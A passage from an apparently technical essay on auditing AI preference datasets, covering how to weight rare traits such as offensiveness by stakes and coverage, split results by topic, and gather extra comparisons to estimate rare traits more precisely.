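| refuses to answer | 525 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 |
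| is more offensive | 52 | 33 | 10 | 101 |
| uses more emojis | 16 | 106 | 6 | 35 |

A ranking that ignores coverage gives a vote for an offensive answer 101 times the weight of a vote for a formatted one, which some safety teams might accept. But it also gives a vote for emojis 35 times the weight, just because emojis are rare, and few people would accept that. Rarity is a poor substitute for harm, so an auditor who cares about stakes should state them directly.

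The obvious drawback is that the weights are subjective. Gan and colleagues say that users assign them according to their own interpretation. With 40 weights to choose, an auditor could put almost any trait first. One safeguard is to publish the weight each trait would need to overtake the top-ranked one. Readers can then decide for themselves whether rewarding an offensive answer is at least 33 times as bad as rewarding unnecessary headings.

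Weights also have to allow for context. Refusing to help with a burglary and refusing to help with homework are the same trait on the Feedback Forensics list, but voting against the refusal is harmful only in the burglary case.

Stakes can also affect which traits an audit flags. Suppose missing a hazard is 20 times as bad as investigating a false alarm. The auditor should then investigate any trait with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 5%) of being a hazard. For example, the toolkit greys out "reinforces user's anger more" on Arena. If that trait won 18 out of 30 comparisons, there would be roughly a one in four chance that its true strength is above 0.3, assuming that all strengths were equally likely beforehand. An auditor who counts a strength above 0.3 as a hazard should read the 30 comparisons, even though the result is not significant.

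Kirchgessner and colleagues used the stakes to justify ignoring rare patterns. They required at least 1,000 cases because the supermarket chain makes its marketing decisions for the whole country, so a pattern among fewer customers would not be worth acting on. A developer has no such reason to ignore a rare preference for illegal advice.

### Coverage within a topic

A trait can be rare overall but common for one kind of prompt. If 40 of Arena's 70 offensive comparisons came from 500 requests for jokes and insults, coverage would be 8% within that topic and 0.3% elsewhere. With strength unchanged, the coverage-weighted strength within the topic would be 0.059, about 11 times the overall figure.

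This approach lets an auditor keep the weighted score and still notice problems in individual topics. The overall score is the average of the topic scores, weighted by each topic's share of the prompts, so nothing is counted twice. The tools mostly exist already, since the Arena conversations have topic labels and the web app can group results by a dataset column.

Splitting the data by topic leaves smaller samples and requires more tests. With 20 topics and 40 traits, there are 800 tests. Under a Bonferroni correction, a trait with 40 comparisons in a topic would need to win at least 33 of them, which is a strength of 0.65. If offensiveness had a strength of 0.74 in that topic, it would pass only narrowly.

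The auditor can also change a trait's coverage by choosing a narrower or broader topic. Offensiveness might separate 80% of the pairs in "requests for insults", and so look like a central feature of the data, but only 1% of the pairs in "creative writing". The auditor should therefore fix the topics before looking at the votes, and report each topic's share of the dataset next to its scores.

### Extra comparisons for rare traits

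None of these methods makes a strength estimate based on 70 comparisons more precise. Narrowing the margin of error for offensiveness to ±0.05 would take about 700 comparisons where that trait applies, ten times as many as the Arena sample contains.

The extra votes already exist on Arena. An auditor could have a judge check only for offensiveness in the 90,000 publicly released comparisons that Findeis and colleagues left out. This should turn up about 630 more cases.

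Before paying annotators to label a new dataset, developers can check which traits it will be able to measure, because WIMHF finds and describes the differences between responses without using any votes. They can then send annotators more of the pairs that differ in a rare trait.

Movva and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual annotators in Community Alignment. Most of them dislike paragraphs where a list would do, but an estimated 18% prefer paragraphs. The researchers estimated each person's preference from up to 16 of their conversations. When only a few were available, choosing those whose responses differed most in this respect improved predictions more than choosing at random. The improvements were small, at most 1.1% on AUC, a standard measure of how well predictions separate preferred responses from rejected ones. Preferring paragraphs is also not rare in that dataset, so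 the experiment supports the sampling method more than its use for rare hazards.

Targeted comparisons distort coverage if the auditor adds them to the random sample. Adding 630 offensive pairs to the original 10,000 would raise the apparent coverage from 0.7% to 6.6%, and the coverage-weighted strength from 0.005 to about 0.049. The auditor should calculate coverage from the random sample alone and use the extra pairs only to estimate strength. Picking the pairs with the largest differences can also bias the strength estimate, because people may react differently to a vicious insult than to mild rudeness.

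Someone also has to decide which rare traits deserve the extra work. A company that never looks for additional pairs involving offensiveness can truthfully keep reporting that its estimate for that trait is uncertain.
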